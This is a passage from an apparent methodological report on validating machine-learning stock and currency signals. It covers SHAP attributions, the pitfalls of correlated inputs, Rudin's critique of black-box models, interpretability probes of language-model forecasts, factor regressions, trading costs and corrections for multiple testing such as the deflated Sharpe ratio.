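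Li and colleagues applied the method to monthly returns on all pairs of ten major currencies. They trained a random forest, a gradient boosting machine (both built from many decision trees) and a neural network on data from 1990 to 2015, then tested them on data from January 2016 to March 2019. The models used only five inputs: the difference between the two countries' interest rates, the currency's inflation-adjusted change over five years, its change over the past year, the difference between the two countries' stock market returns, and turbulence, a measure of how unusual recent currency movements are.

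The relative sizes of the linear effects were nearly identical in all three models, and the largest interaction in each was between interest rates and turbulence. In calm markets the models favoured currencies with high interest rates, which is the carry trade. In very turbulent markets they did the reverse. Earlier research had found that the carry trade behaves this way, so the explanation gave a validator a specific result to check against outside evidence.

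The researchers also asked which effects earned money. They built one portfolio from the linear effects alone, then added the pairwise interactions, then the nonlinear effects, and finally used the full model. They attributed each increase in return to what they had just added. They added interactions before nonlinear effects because an interaction can turn a purchase into a short sale, whereas a nonlinear effect mostly changes the size of the position.

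In all three models, the pairwise interactions would have caused a large loss in 2002, but interactions among three or more inputs prevented it. The fingerprint measures those higher-order interactions only as a remainder, so a validator can see that together they prevented the loss, but not which of them were responsible.

| Strategy | Return divided by risk, 1990–2015 (training) | Return divided by risk, 2016–March 2019 (test) |
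|---|---|---|
| Carry trade alone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Linear regression | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 1.08 | 0.95 |

The gradient boosting machine and the neural network far outperformed the regression in training, but all four models performed almost equally in the test period. The test lasted little more than three years, so each ratio has a standard error of about 0.55, which is too large for the gaps between the models to be meaningful. The fingerprint explained what the models had learned, but the test provided no evidence that the parts a regression would miss improved performance.

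### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose that two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and average zero. The models $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$ then give the same prediction for every company that exists. No backtest could separate them. The widely used form of SHAP does, because it replaces one input with values from other companies while it holds the other input fixed, and so runs the models on combinations that never occur. For a company with $x_1=x_2=1$ the results are:

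| Model | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x_1-x_2$ | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In the last row $x_2$ even has a negative value, although companies with a high $x_2$ always get high predictions.

Another form of SHAP replaces the missing inputs only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Knowing $x_1$ then means knowing $x_2$, so all three models get SHAP values of 1 and 1. The explanation no longer depends on which of the equivalent models the training produced. But for the model $2x_1$, it attributes half the prediction to $x_2$, which the model never uses. This form describes the information in the data rather than the model's arithmetic, which the other form describes. The two agree only when the inputs are independent.

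Real company characteristics are seldom identical, but many are similar. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, point out that trading signals and firm characteristics can be strongly related, and cite evidence that SHAP can mislead if it treats related inputs as independent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, a model that predicts $2x_1$ and one that predicts $x_1+x_2$ have predictions with a correlation of 0.97. Returns are so noisy that decades of data might not show which model is better. Training the same network twice could easily produce one model that uses only $x_1$ and another that uses both inputs.

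This undermines the sign check, the most useful check in the previous section. Momentum and closeness to the high for the year are both near the top of Demirbaga and Xu's ranking, and they tend to go together because shares that have risen a lot are often near their highs. If a network has learned something like $3x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ is momentum and $x_2$ is closeness to the high, SHAP will show that being near the high lowers the prediction. A validator might then reject the model for having the wrong sign or, worse, somebody might invent a reason why the sign should be negative. The fingerprint has the same weakness, since partial dependence also combines input values that never occur together.

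A validator can add up the SHAP values of related inputs. In the table they sum to 2 in every row, which supports a stable conclusion about price trends as a group, though not about either input alone. A formula is better here because anyone who reads $2x_1$ knows that the signal uses only $x_1$. The reader still has to find out whether investors are reacting to $x_1$ or to the other input.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

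*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made the best-known case against explaining black boxes. The paper was mainly about courts and hospitals, where researchers were adding explanation methods to models that nobody could read. Rudin argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

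She added that even an explanation that agrees almost perfectly with a model may use different information from the model. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may not depend on race beyond that correlation. The problem is the same as with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Similarly, a surrogate for a stock-picking network could make the network appear to avoid small companies when it has no data on size.

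Rudin also denied that accuracy requires a black box. For data with meaningful columns, she found that simple and complex models usually perform about the same. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. Whether this also holds for predicting returns has to be tested. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her conclusion that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without first proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

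Günther and colleagues have since formalized part of her objection. They consider a user who knows the type of model and sees its prediction for one case. Many models of that type would give the same prediction, and an explanation is informative if it narrows down how those models could behave on other cases. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The tree could still predict anything for other companies, whatever SHAP values the user sees for one, and the same holds for any finite number of explanations. SHAP does become informative for shallow trees.

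The theorem concerns only what an explanation guarantees, so a method without guarantees may still be right most of the time. But the theorem means a validator gains from keeping the model simple, even if an explanation will accompany it. Popular boosted-tree programs usually add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the sum can be far more complicated than any single tree.

Günther and colleagues also review research showing that a provider can manipulate explanation methods, or develop a model so that its explanations always look harmless, and that auditors have trouble detecting this afterwards. This is a serious objection to accepting a manager's explanations without access to the model, because the manager wants the allocator's money.

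The replies to Rudin mostly concede that explanations are approximate but argue that they are still useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. They also cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The radiologists were better at both accepting correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. In another study, explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its inputs.

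The second result carries over to investment fairly well, because a validator wants to predict how a model will react. The radiology result carries over less well. A radiologist can check whether the highlighted area of a lung contains a lesion, but an investor has no comparable way to check a stock forecast, and next month's return is too noisy to show whether overruling the model was wise. Hatherley and colleagues themselves report that explanations can fail to expose a model's reliance on chance correlations, which is the main danger in a backtest.

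Whether a model is readable also has to be checked. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language software, quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that calling a method inherently interpretable is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". For example, few people could tell from the formula for AgonAlpha, a signal built from option prices, when more expensive puts would raise the score. A good explanation of a modest network may help a validator more than a very long formula. Mathematical analysis is occasionally more useful than either, as when the economist Stefan Nagel worked out what one complex market-timing model was actually doing.

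### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which characteristics drive returns, so it's hard to tell whether an explanation of a return model is correct. Brigo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing a well-understood problem. They used the Heston model, a standard way to price options when the share's volatility varies randomly. It has five parameters, including today's variance, the long-run variance and the speed at which variance returns to its long-run level. Specialists know roughly which options reveal each parameter. For instance, options that expire soon and have a strike price close to the current share price should reveal today's variance.

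The researchers drew random parameters for the Heston model and used it to generate 10,000 sets of 88 implied volatilities. They then trained two neural networks to recover the parameters from the volatilities. One network was fully connected, like the one in the previous section, and had 10,396 trainable parameters. The other was convolutional, a design popular for images, and had 19,825. The researchers used several methods to explain the networks' predictions on the 1,500 sets they had held back.

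LIME did badly. The options it ranked as most influential were scattered over the grid with no pattern, and the researchers point out that LIME can give different answers for the same prediction each time it runs, because it depends on random numbers. Shapley values mostly matched what specialists would expect. For today's variance, the fully connected network's highest-ranked options were all short-dated and close to the current price, while the convolutional network's ranking included long-dated options. The convolutional network was also less accurate on this parameter, with an average error of 6.47% against 1.07%, so the Shapley values had shown which network had learned the wrong relationship.

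This is good evidence for Shapley values over LIME, but the test was easy in two ways. The specialists' expectations are rules of thumb about which options should matter, so the researchers could check only the general pattern and not the size of each attribution. The simulated data also contained no noise, and both networks had learned something close to the truth. Return models are much further from the truth. The best signal Yang and colleagues tested accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in returns, so much of what a return model learns is likely to be noise, and SHAP will attribute that noise to the model's inputs as readily as the rest.

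Hatherley and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers applied explanation methods to untrained networks, and some of the explanations still looked reassuring. A validator can run a similar check by shuffling the returns in the training data, retraining the model, and looking at the new SHAP ranking. If the new ranking looks just as sensible as the original, the original is not evidence for the model.

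### How stable the attributions are

An attribution that changes every year is a poor basis for judging the future. Liang and colleagues measured how attributions varied by year for two models, boosted trees and a neural network, that traded US shares daily from 2006 to 2024. They traced each input's effect through position sizes and the amount of trading to the portfolio's Sharpe ratio. They then calculated each input's yearly contribution to that ratio and tested whether it could be due to chance.

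About 10% of these yearly contributions were significant at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. For the other combinations of input and year, the data could not show whether the input had helped or hurt the portfolio. Liang and colleagues also found that inputs with a large effect on the positions did not necessarily have a large effect on the Sharpe ratio. Some inputs improved returns before costs but caused so much trading that they reduced returns after costs. An ordinary SHAP ranking of the model's inputs would miss this, because it explains what the model does without measuring whether that is profitable.

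The contributions were partly stable. They were similar in the two models, and each input's effect on the amount of trading persisted strongly from year to year. The researchers used past contributions to strengthen or weaken the influence of individual inputs without retraining the models. For the neural network, the Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83, while average daily turnover fell from 26.7% of the portfolio to 13.0%. Most of that gain came from trading less. For the boosted trees, the Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.62 to 0.76 when the researchers averaged the contributions over both models. Trading costs recur far more reliably than returns do, so explanations may be better for identifying inputs that add trading costs than inputs that add returns.

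Other evidence is mixed. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) observes that studies of return prediction mostly calculate SHAP values once for the whole sample. It describes a study of real estate funds in which the most important variables changed between the 2008 financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. Such a shift could mean that the market changed or that the model fitted noise, and SHAP values can't distinguish between the two. More encouragingly, *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that the same few inputs ranked highest across cryptocurrencies, and that the directions of their effects agreed with existing theory. It also checks for inputs whose effect changed sign between parts of the data, an easy test for any validator to copy.

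The gaps between SHAP values matter as well as their order. In *Shapley in Context* (2026), researchers repeatedly used a language model to judge financial text and calculated how much each part of the text affected the judgement. The rankings were very stable when the attributions were far apart and varied between runs when they were close together. A committee that sees only a list of the top ten inputs can't tell whether the ranking is stable, so it should ask for the values and their spread over repeated runs.

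### Looking inside language models

Investors increasingly use language models to turn news into forecasts, and there the input is text instead of named columns. An analyst can ask such a model for its reasons. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tested whether the reasons match what happens inside. A language model processes text in layers and passes a long list of numbers from one layer to the next. Each number plays a part in many concepts, so an analyst can't interpret it alone. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list $x$ as a much longer list $h$ of which most entries are zero:

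$$h=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=W_{\text{dec}}h$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term makes the reconstruction $x'$ resemble $x$, and the second pushes entries of $h$ towards zero. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognisable theme.

The autoencoder, which Google DeepMind built for its model Gemma, has 131,072 features covering all kinds of subjects. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues chose 46 economic topics, such as inventory and monetary policy, generated example texts for each, and found 7,278 features that responded to them. They then used Gemma to forecast fourteen economic quantities from Wall Street Journal articles. They measured each feature's contribution by multiplying its value by the forecast's sensitivity to it. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance topics accounted for 61% of the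 total contribution, as one would hope.

They also asked the model to weight the same topics by importance. Its answers matched the measured contributions well for some forecasts, but for four of the fourteen, including the Treasury bill rate and the yield on top-rated corporate bonds, the match was not statistically significant. A language model's explanation of its own forecast is therefore weak evidence of how it made the forecast.

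In one case the model's explanation was clearly wrong. Given news of a housing crisis, it predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise because nervous investors would rush to buy safe assets. But heavy buying raises the price of Treasury bills and lowers the rate. When the researchers increased the value of a feature linked to quantitative easing (central banks' bond purchases), the model predicted a fall instead, and its forecasts for 2008 moved close to those of professional forecasters. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects the forecast. But the researchers already knew what central banks had done in 2008, and an analyst at the time would have had to guess which feature to adjust.

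Tatsat and Shater (2025), at Barclays, tried several of these techniques in *Beyond the Black Box*, which Risk.net published in September 2026. They call their work the first of its kind in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed applications to financial services. With GPT-2, an early language model, they converted the numbers in each layer into the next word that the model would choose if it stopped there. After a prompt about good earnings, the early layers favoured "fall" over "rise" for the share price, and the later layers shifted to "rise". They also copied parts of the model's internal state from one prompt to another, and found that the parts with the most influence on the answer were in layers 8 and 10. Both experiments show where in the network the answer forms, but they don't measure whether it is a good forecast.

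In their clearest measurement, they asked a small version of Gemma to sort financial sentences into five classes, from very positive to very negative, and compared the results with human labels. When they strengthened a feature associated with credit risk, the number of very positive sentences that the model labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953. All but three of the 299 additional correct labels came from sentences it had previously called somewhat positive, so the adjustment mostly moved the line between two neighbouring classes. The model also mislabelled fewer neutral sentences as somewhat positive, 36 instead of 132. The test measured only agreement with human labels, so it does not establish that the adjustment would improve forecasts.

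Tatsat and Shater also built a decision tree that predicts from headlines whether a share will rise or fall. The tree relied on features for financial terms, ticker symbols and place names, with ticker symbols pointing to a rise. They describe the features as intuitive. The autoencoder has made the input readable, but it doesn't explain why mentioning a ticker should make a share go up, and a validator who remembers the portfolio based on the third letter of the ticker would want to know.

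Chen, Didisheim and colleagues tested forecasts of stock returns from company news, using either a language model's original internal numbers or the 7,278 economic features. A long-short portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.67 with the original numbers and 5.22 with the features. Strategies based on fresh news have to trade often, so the comparison is more informative than the level of either ratio. Both portfolios also use the same language model, so any knowledge of past events from its training probably helps both.

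In this test, naming the inputs did not reduce performance, but a model that combines 7,278 named inputs is still far too big to read. The fifty most predictive features alone had a Sharpe ratio of 3.84, still slightly above that of the original numbers, and a validator could review them one at a time. For each feature, the validator would need to confirm that it responds to what its label describes, and then ask why news on that subject should take time to reach the share price.

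## How is a learned signal tested against an economic rationale?

A rationale is testable if it implies something besides the profits that prompted it. In the inventory example, an investor shorts stocks with high inventory ratios on the rationale that other investors are slow to notice unsold goods piling up. A validator can start by testing this rationale directly and finish by correcting for luck. With a neural network, the validator must first probe the network to find out which rationale its predictions fit.

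### Where, when and for which companies

If the inventory rationale is right, several other things should be true:

- Companies with the most new inventory should report weaker profits over the following quarters. Otherwise there is no bad news for investors to miss.
- Much of the signal's return should arrive around earnings announcements, when investors learn the bad news. The three days around each of four yearly announcements make up about 5% of trading days, so a share of the return near 5% would count against the rationale and a share of 30% would support it.
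- The return should be larger among manufacturers and retailers than among software companies.
- It should also be larger among companies that few analysts follow.

The prediction about profits is especially useful because it doesn't involve share prices. Thousands of companies publish accounts every year, and profits are much easier to predict than returns.

Comparisons between groups of companies are less reliable. Suppose the signal earns 0.40% a month among neglected companies and 0.15% among well-followed ones, and each figure has a standard error of 0.15%. If the two are independent, the difference of 0.25% has a standard error of 0.21% and a t-statistic of only 1.2, so a true prediction could still fail the test. Companies can also be grouped in dozens of ways, so the validator should write down the comparisons before looking at any results.

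A pattern can also fit more than one explanation. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, studied deep-learning models that pick US stocks. CUHK Business School's *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks* reports that these strategies earned more when investor sentiment and market volatility were high and when shares were hard to trade. Mispricing would produce this pattern, because informed traders find it harder to correct errors at such times. But those are also the times when recorded prices differ most from the prices an investor could actually get, so profits that exist only on paper would show the same pattern.

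### Comparing the signal with known factors

The next step is a regression of the signal's monthly long-short return on the returns of known factors. With the five factors that Fama and French use, the equation is

$$r_t=\alpha+\beta_1\,\text{MKT}_t+\beta_2\,\text{SMB}_t+\beta_3\,\text{HML}_t+\beta_4\,\text{RMW}_t+\beta_5\,\text{CMA}_t+\varepsilon_t$$

MKT is the market's return above cash. The other four are long-short portfolios: small companies against large ones (SMB), cheap against expensive (HML), profitable against unprofitable (RMW), and companies that invest little against those that invest heavily (CMA). Each $\beta$ measures how strongly the signal's portfolio moves with a factor, $\varepsilon_t$ is the month's unexplained movement, and $\alpha$ is the average return that the factors don't explain.

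Suppose the inventory portfolio earns 0.50% a month. It has a $\beta$ of 0.8 on CMA, which earns 0.30% a month, and 0.5 on RMW, which earns 0.28%. Its other betas are zero. The two factors account for 0.24% + 0.14% = 0.38%, so an investor could have earned most of the return by holding them. Alpha is the remaining 0.12%. If its standard error is 0.10%, its t-statistic is 1.2.

This doesn't refute the rationale. A company that fills its warehouses is, in a sense, investing heavily, so the same mistake by other investors may produce both returns. A large alpha can also mislead, since it may come from a factor that the regression leaves out. With black-box models, the style can also change. A network that trades with momentum half the time and against it the other half may have a momentum beta of about zero, and any profit from switching at the right moment will show up as alpha.

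Researchers can also compare a signal with the most similar published ones. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, for example, uses a standard protocol that compares each new signal with more than 200 documented ones.

Subtracting the benchmark's return before testing matters a great deal for a strategy that only buys shares. In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng (2026) planted real signals in simulated strategies and ran a set of acceptance tests on them. The benchmark's daily volatility was 2.1%, while the volatility specific to each strategy was only 0.7%. On total returns, the tests rejected every candidate, including true signals with a t-statistic of 4. Once the benchmark was subtracted, the tests detected true signals of that strength in 98% of runs. A validator who didn't know that some signals were real would probably have concluded from the first result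 that the candidates were bad.

### Tiny stocks and trading costs

Many signals do best among microcaps, the smallest companies. These make up about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of total market value, according to *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A large fund cannot buy enough of them to affect its returns much.

Avramov and colleagues tested how much their models' returns depended on companies whose shares are hard to trade. The models earned a risk-adjusted return of 0.75% to 1.88% a month on US stocks between 1987 and 2017. According to CUHK Business School, the payoff was 62% lower without microcaps, 68% lower without unrated companies, and 80% lower without companies near a rating downgrade. Most of the profit, though not all, therefore came from hard-to-trade shares. The strategies also held up in crises, when the best method gained 3.56% a month without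 microcaps while the market lost 6.91%.

The test also has to account for trading costs. Suppose a portfolio replaces 60% of its holdings on each side every month and pays 0.25% of the value of each trade. Each side sells 60% and buys 60%, which costs 0.30% of that side's value, so the two sides together cost 0.60% a month and reduce a 1% return to 0.40%. Avramov and colleagues found that reasonable costs reduced performance further because the models traded often and took extreme positions.

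Trading costs also rise with the size of the fund, because large orders move the price. In a common model, the price moves in proportion to the square root of the order's size, so a fund that trades four times as much pays twice as much per share in price impact. A backtest that assumes a flat cost can therefore be accurate for a small fund but not for a large one.

Training a model without trading costs and subtracting them afterwards can also be unfair, because nothing in the training encouraged it to trade less. *Trading Volume Alpha* (Goyenko, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) forecasts trading volume to estimate trading costs, and its out-of-sample results were better when the model was trained directly on the economic objective. The investment writer Larry Swedroe describes a study that also removed "factor hindsight", the use of predictors that nobody had published at the time.

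If the rationale is that investors neglect small companies, a test that leaves them out excludes the companies the rationale applies to. If the signal fails that test, a large investor can't earn the return, but the rationale may still be true.

### Imposing signs and shapes

The inventory rationale implies that, other things being equal, more new inventory should never raise the predicted return. A researcher can build this rule into some models. For instance, software for boosted decision trees can reject any split that would violate it.

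For linear models, Avramov's lecture slides describe a softer method, which shrinks the slopes towards values implied by economic theory. Suppose theory suggests a slope of −0.2, give or take 0.1, and the data give +0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The Bayesian estimate weights each number by one over its squared uncertainty:

$$\frac{100\times(-0.2)+25\times 0.1}{100+25}=-0.14$$

The theory outweighs the data here because the data are noisier.

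A researcher can test a sign rule by training the model with and without it and comparing the results out-of-sample. If the restricted version does about as well, any sign reversals in the unrestricted version were probably noise. If it does clearly worse, the rationale may be incomplete, as when a company builds up inventory for a successful launch. The sign in the restricted model isn't evidence for the rationale, because the researcher imposed it. A network can also get around the rule through related inputs, for example by using growth in total assets when the rule covers only inventory growth.

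An economic rationale may predict the shape of the relationship between a signal and returns as well as its direction. If the validator sorts companies into ten groups by new inventory, for example, returns should fall fairly steadily from the group with the least to the group with the most. If only the group with the most has low returns, a few unusual companies may be responsible.

### Other markets and periods

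If investors in general are slow to notice unsold goods, the inventory signal should work in London and Tokyo as well as New York. The rationale for the trade in downgraded bonds is that rules force insurers to sell them, so the trade should earn less in a country without such rules. If it earned just as much there, the rationale would be wrong, even though the signal had passed another backtest.

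Foreign data add less information than the same number of extra years from one market would, because markets move together. If a signal's returns in two countries have a correlation of 0.5 and equal volatility, 20 years of data from each country give about as much information as 27 years from one.

Testing on later periods is more common. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) reports this test on Gençay's own trading system, using a fund that holds gold. The system gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold gained 257%. But a good result in a later period can be luck, as it was for the ticker strategy. In a test on 39 exchange-traded funds, a portfolio with random weights earned 23% over the same nine years.

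Reusing the later period for more tests makes it more likely that a signal will pass by luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, point out that the usual hold-out method assumes a single test. A researcher who tests 20 worthless signals on the same held-out data at the 5% level should expect one to pass.

The forecast horizon can also help test a model's rationale. Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies* describes models whose monthly predictions earned roughly twice the annualized alpha of their yearly ones. The monthly predictions relied largely on measures of trading frictions, while the yearly ones relied more on fundamental data such as valuations. If a monthly model is said to profit from investors' slow reactions to company accounts, a validator should check whether the accounts actually drive its predictions.

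### Shuffled and artificial data

A validator can break the link between a signal and returns, then count how often chance produces a result at least as good. One version randomly reassigns the signal's values among companies within each month. Another keeps the signal in place and shuffles the months of the returns. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the fraction of them that did at least as well as the real signal.

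Shuffling months is the harder test for a signal that changes slowly. A company that ranks high in one month usually ranks high in the next, so some of the link between signal and returns remains after the shuffle. If a search produced the signal, the validator should rerun the whole search on each shuffled dataset, since shuffling only the selected signal does not account for the rejected candidates. Shuffling cannot show why a signal works, and a signal that merely copies the value factor or uses future prices would pass easily.

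A model can also be tested on artificial data, where the researcher knows the right answer. A validator can generate returns with realistic noise, add an inventory effect of a chosen size, train the model and check whether it detects the effect. Training the model on data without the effect shows how readily it detects one that isn't there. Nagel used artificial returns with reversals to show that a complex market-timing model still followed a momentum strategy.

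Zheng used planted signals to evaluate the acceptance tests. The tests required a strategy to make money in at least three of four subperiods, stay profitable without its five best days, have enough observations, and pass a correction for the number of candidates. The table covers the runs built on real Chinese fund returns, with 400 repetitions per row.

| Expected t-statistic of the planted signals | Chance that the best backtest was a false signal | Runs in which the tests accepted anything | False signals among those accepted |
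|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% |

The tests prevented nearly all mistakes when the signals were weak, because they rejected nearly everything. When the signals were stronger, picking the best backtest was already safe, and at a t-statistic of 2.5 the tests rejected about 60% of the opportunities for little benefit.

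Zheng also compared the tests with a rule that accepted the best backtest at random, as often as the tests accepted a signal. In one set of simulations with weak signals, 20% of the randomly accepted signals were false, compared with none of those that passed the tests. But the tests accepted only about 19 signals in 400 runs, so the difference is about four false signals. The simulated edges were also constant, whereas real ones change and fade, so real signals are probably harder to detect.

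### Drawing a causal graph

Marcos López de Prado proposes that researchers draw a causal graph before they run a regression. The graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. It commits the researcher to a mechanism and determines which other variables the regression should control for.

Leaving a common cause out of a regression can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose investment lowers future returns with a slope of −0.2, and profitability raises them with a slope of 0.5. Suppose also that profitable companies invest more, with a correlation of 0.6, and that all variables are on the same scale. A regression that omits profitability then gives investment a slope of −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1.

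Adding a control variable can also make a regression misleading. Suppose investment lowers a company's credit rating but has no effect on its returns, while good hidden prospects raise both. Among companies with the same rating, those that invested heavily must have better prospects to offset the effect of investing on their rating. A regression that controls for the rating will therefore make investment appear to raise returns. It will also fit the data better than one without the rating, so a researcher who chooses regressions by fit will pick the misleading one.

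Data alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow in a causal graph, and investors can't run experiments on the market, so the graph may be as debatable as the rationale it was meant to test. Some of its implications can be tested. It may imply, for example, that two variables are unrelated once a third is held fixed. But returns are so noisy that most variables appear unrelated to them anyway, so a wrong graph would often pass.

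A forecaster may also not need to know what causes a return. In the rating example, an investor could profit from buying companies that invest heavily and still have good ratings, because the combination reveals good prospects. The weakness, under López de Prado's approach, is that such a relation can break when something else changes. If the agencies started to ignore investment, the trade would stop working. The graph is therefore more useful for judging when a return might end than for deciding whether a prediction is accurate.

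### Correcting for the number of trials

The best of many worthless signals looks good by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 independent signals, none with any edge, on 20 years of data. Each t-statistic is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the largest of 1,000 such draws averages 3.24. Dividing by the square root of 20 gives the best signal's expected annual Sharpe ratio, 0.72. This is higher than the long-run ratios of the market, momentum and value in the first section's table.

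Shorter backtests make this much worse. Bailey and colleagues note that with five years of daily data, trying more than 45 variations of a strategy is likely to produce a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 by chance. The same arithmetic applies, since the best of 45 draws averages about 2.2, and dividing that by the square root of 5 gives about 1.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a signal needs a t-statistic of about 4.06 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it rejects many real signals. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the signals that pass, so its threshold is usually lower.

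Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, dealt with the number of trials and with lopsided returns in one formula. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless trials should reach by luck:

$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

$V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The square bracket approximates the average of the highest of $N$ draws, and for 1,000 trials it gives 3.26 instead of the exact 3.24. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

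$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR}-SR_0}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\frac{4-4\gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}+(\gamma_4-1)\,\widehat{SR}^2}{4\,(T-1)}$$

$\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio, $s$ is its standard error, $T$ is the number of returns, $\gamma_3$ is their skewness and $\gamma_4$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. All Sharpe ratios in the formula are per period, so they are monthly when the returns are monthly. Researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

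Suppose the best of 1,000 signals has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.9 over 240 months. Its t-statistic is 4.0, which would be very strong evidence if it were the only signal tested. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.26, and if the trials vary only by luck, $SR_0$ is 0.21. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.77, well below the threshold of 0.95. The signal would have needed an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.11 to pass. If a researcher had chosen this one hypothesis in advance, $N$ would be 1 and the signal would pass easily.

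In Gençay's experiments, a language model proposed a hundred strategies for US stocks, and the software recorded every test. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search, against 1.15 for holding the stocks. With the correction for 102 trials, the threshold was 1.21 and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. On the next four years of data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

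The correction depends on an accurate count of trials, which is hard to establish because many trials are slight variations of one another. In Gençay's *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a hundred trials amounted to six to eight independent ones. If the 1,000 worthless signals amounted to 50 independent ones, the best signal's expected Sharpe ratio would be 0.50 instead of 0.72. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses this kind of effective number of trials when grading trading strategies.

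A search program can also artificially lower the threshold by adding mediocre candidates, which Gençay shows reduces $V$ faster than the larger $N$ raises the bracket. If a search with 100 trials adds 100 more whose results all equal the average, the threshold falls by about 23%. Gençay's remedies are a minimum value for $V$ and a threshold that can't fall. Of the 37 searches with the correction built in, 36 reported no acceptable strategy, whereas all 16 searches without it reported one. No group of searches chose strategies with a Sharpe ratio clearly above zero on later data.

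If nobody recorded the failed tests, there may be no way to correct for them. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) prove in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* that when reported results come from a search, the share of false discoveries can't be calculated from reported in-sample statistics alone. They use this result to challenge recent studies that relied on such statistics to conclude that most published factors are genuine.

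Statistical significance also doesn't give the probability that a signal works, a confusion López de Prado and colleagues list among the common mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 independent signals have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest are worthless. Over 20 years, about 30 of the real signals and 24 of the worthless ones will have a t-statistic above 1.96, so 44% of the discoveries are false. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false share to about 10%, but only 11 of the 50 real signals pass. If half the signals were real, only 4% of the discoveries would be false at the 1.96 threshold. Testing only signals with a good economic rationale therefore lowers the false share, provided that such signals are real more often.

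Correcting for the number of trials cannot detect bad data. Gençay planted a signal that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, and it did even better on the held-out data, which contained the same error. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, which these corrections also miss. Passing many statistical tests may not predict success either. Zheng reports that the grade from *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, which its developers calibrated on 359,062 backtests, had almost no relation to later performance in a real-market test (rank correlation 0.013).

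### An AI agent proposes 280 formulas

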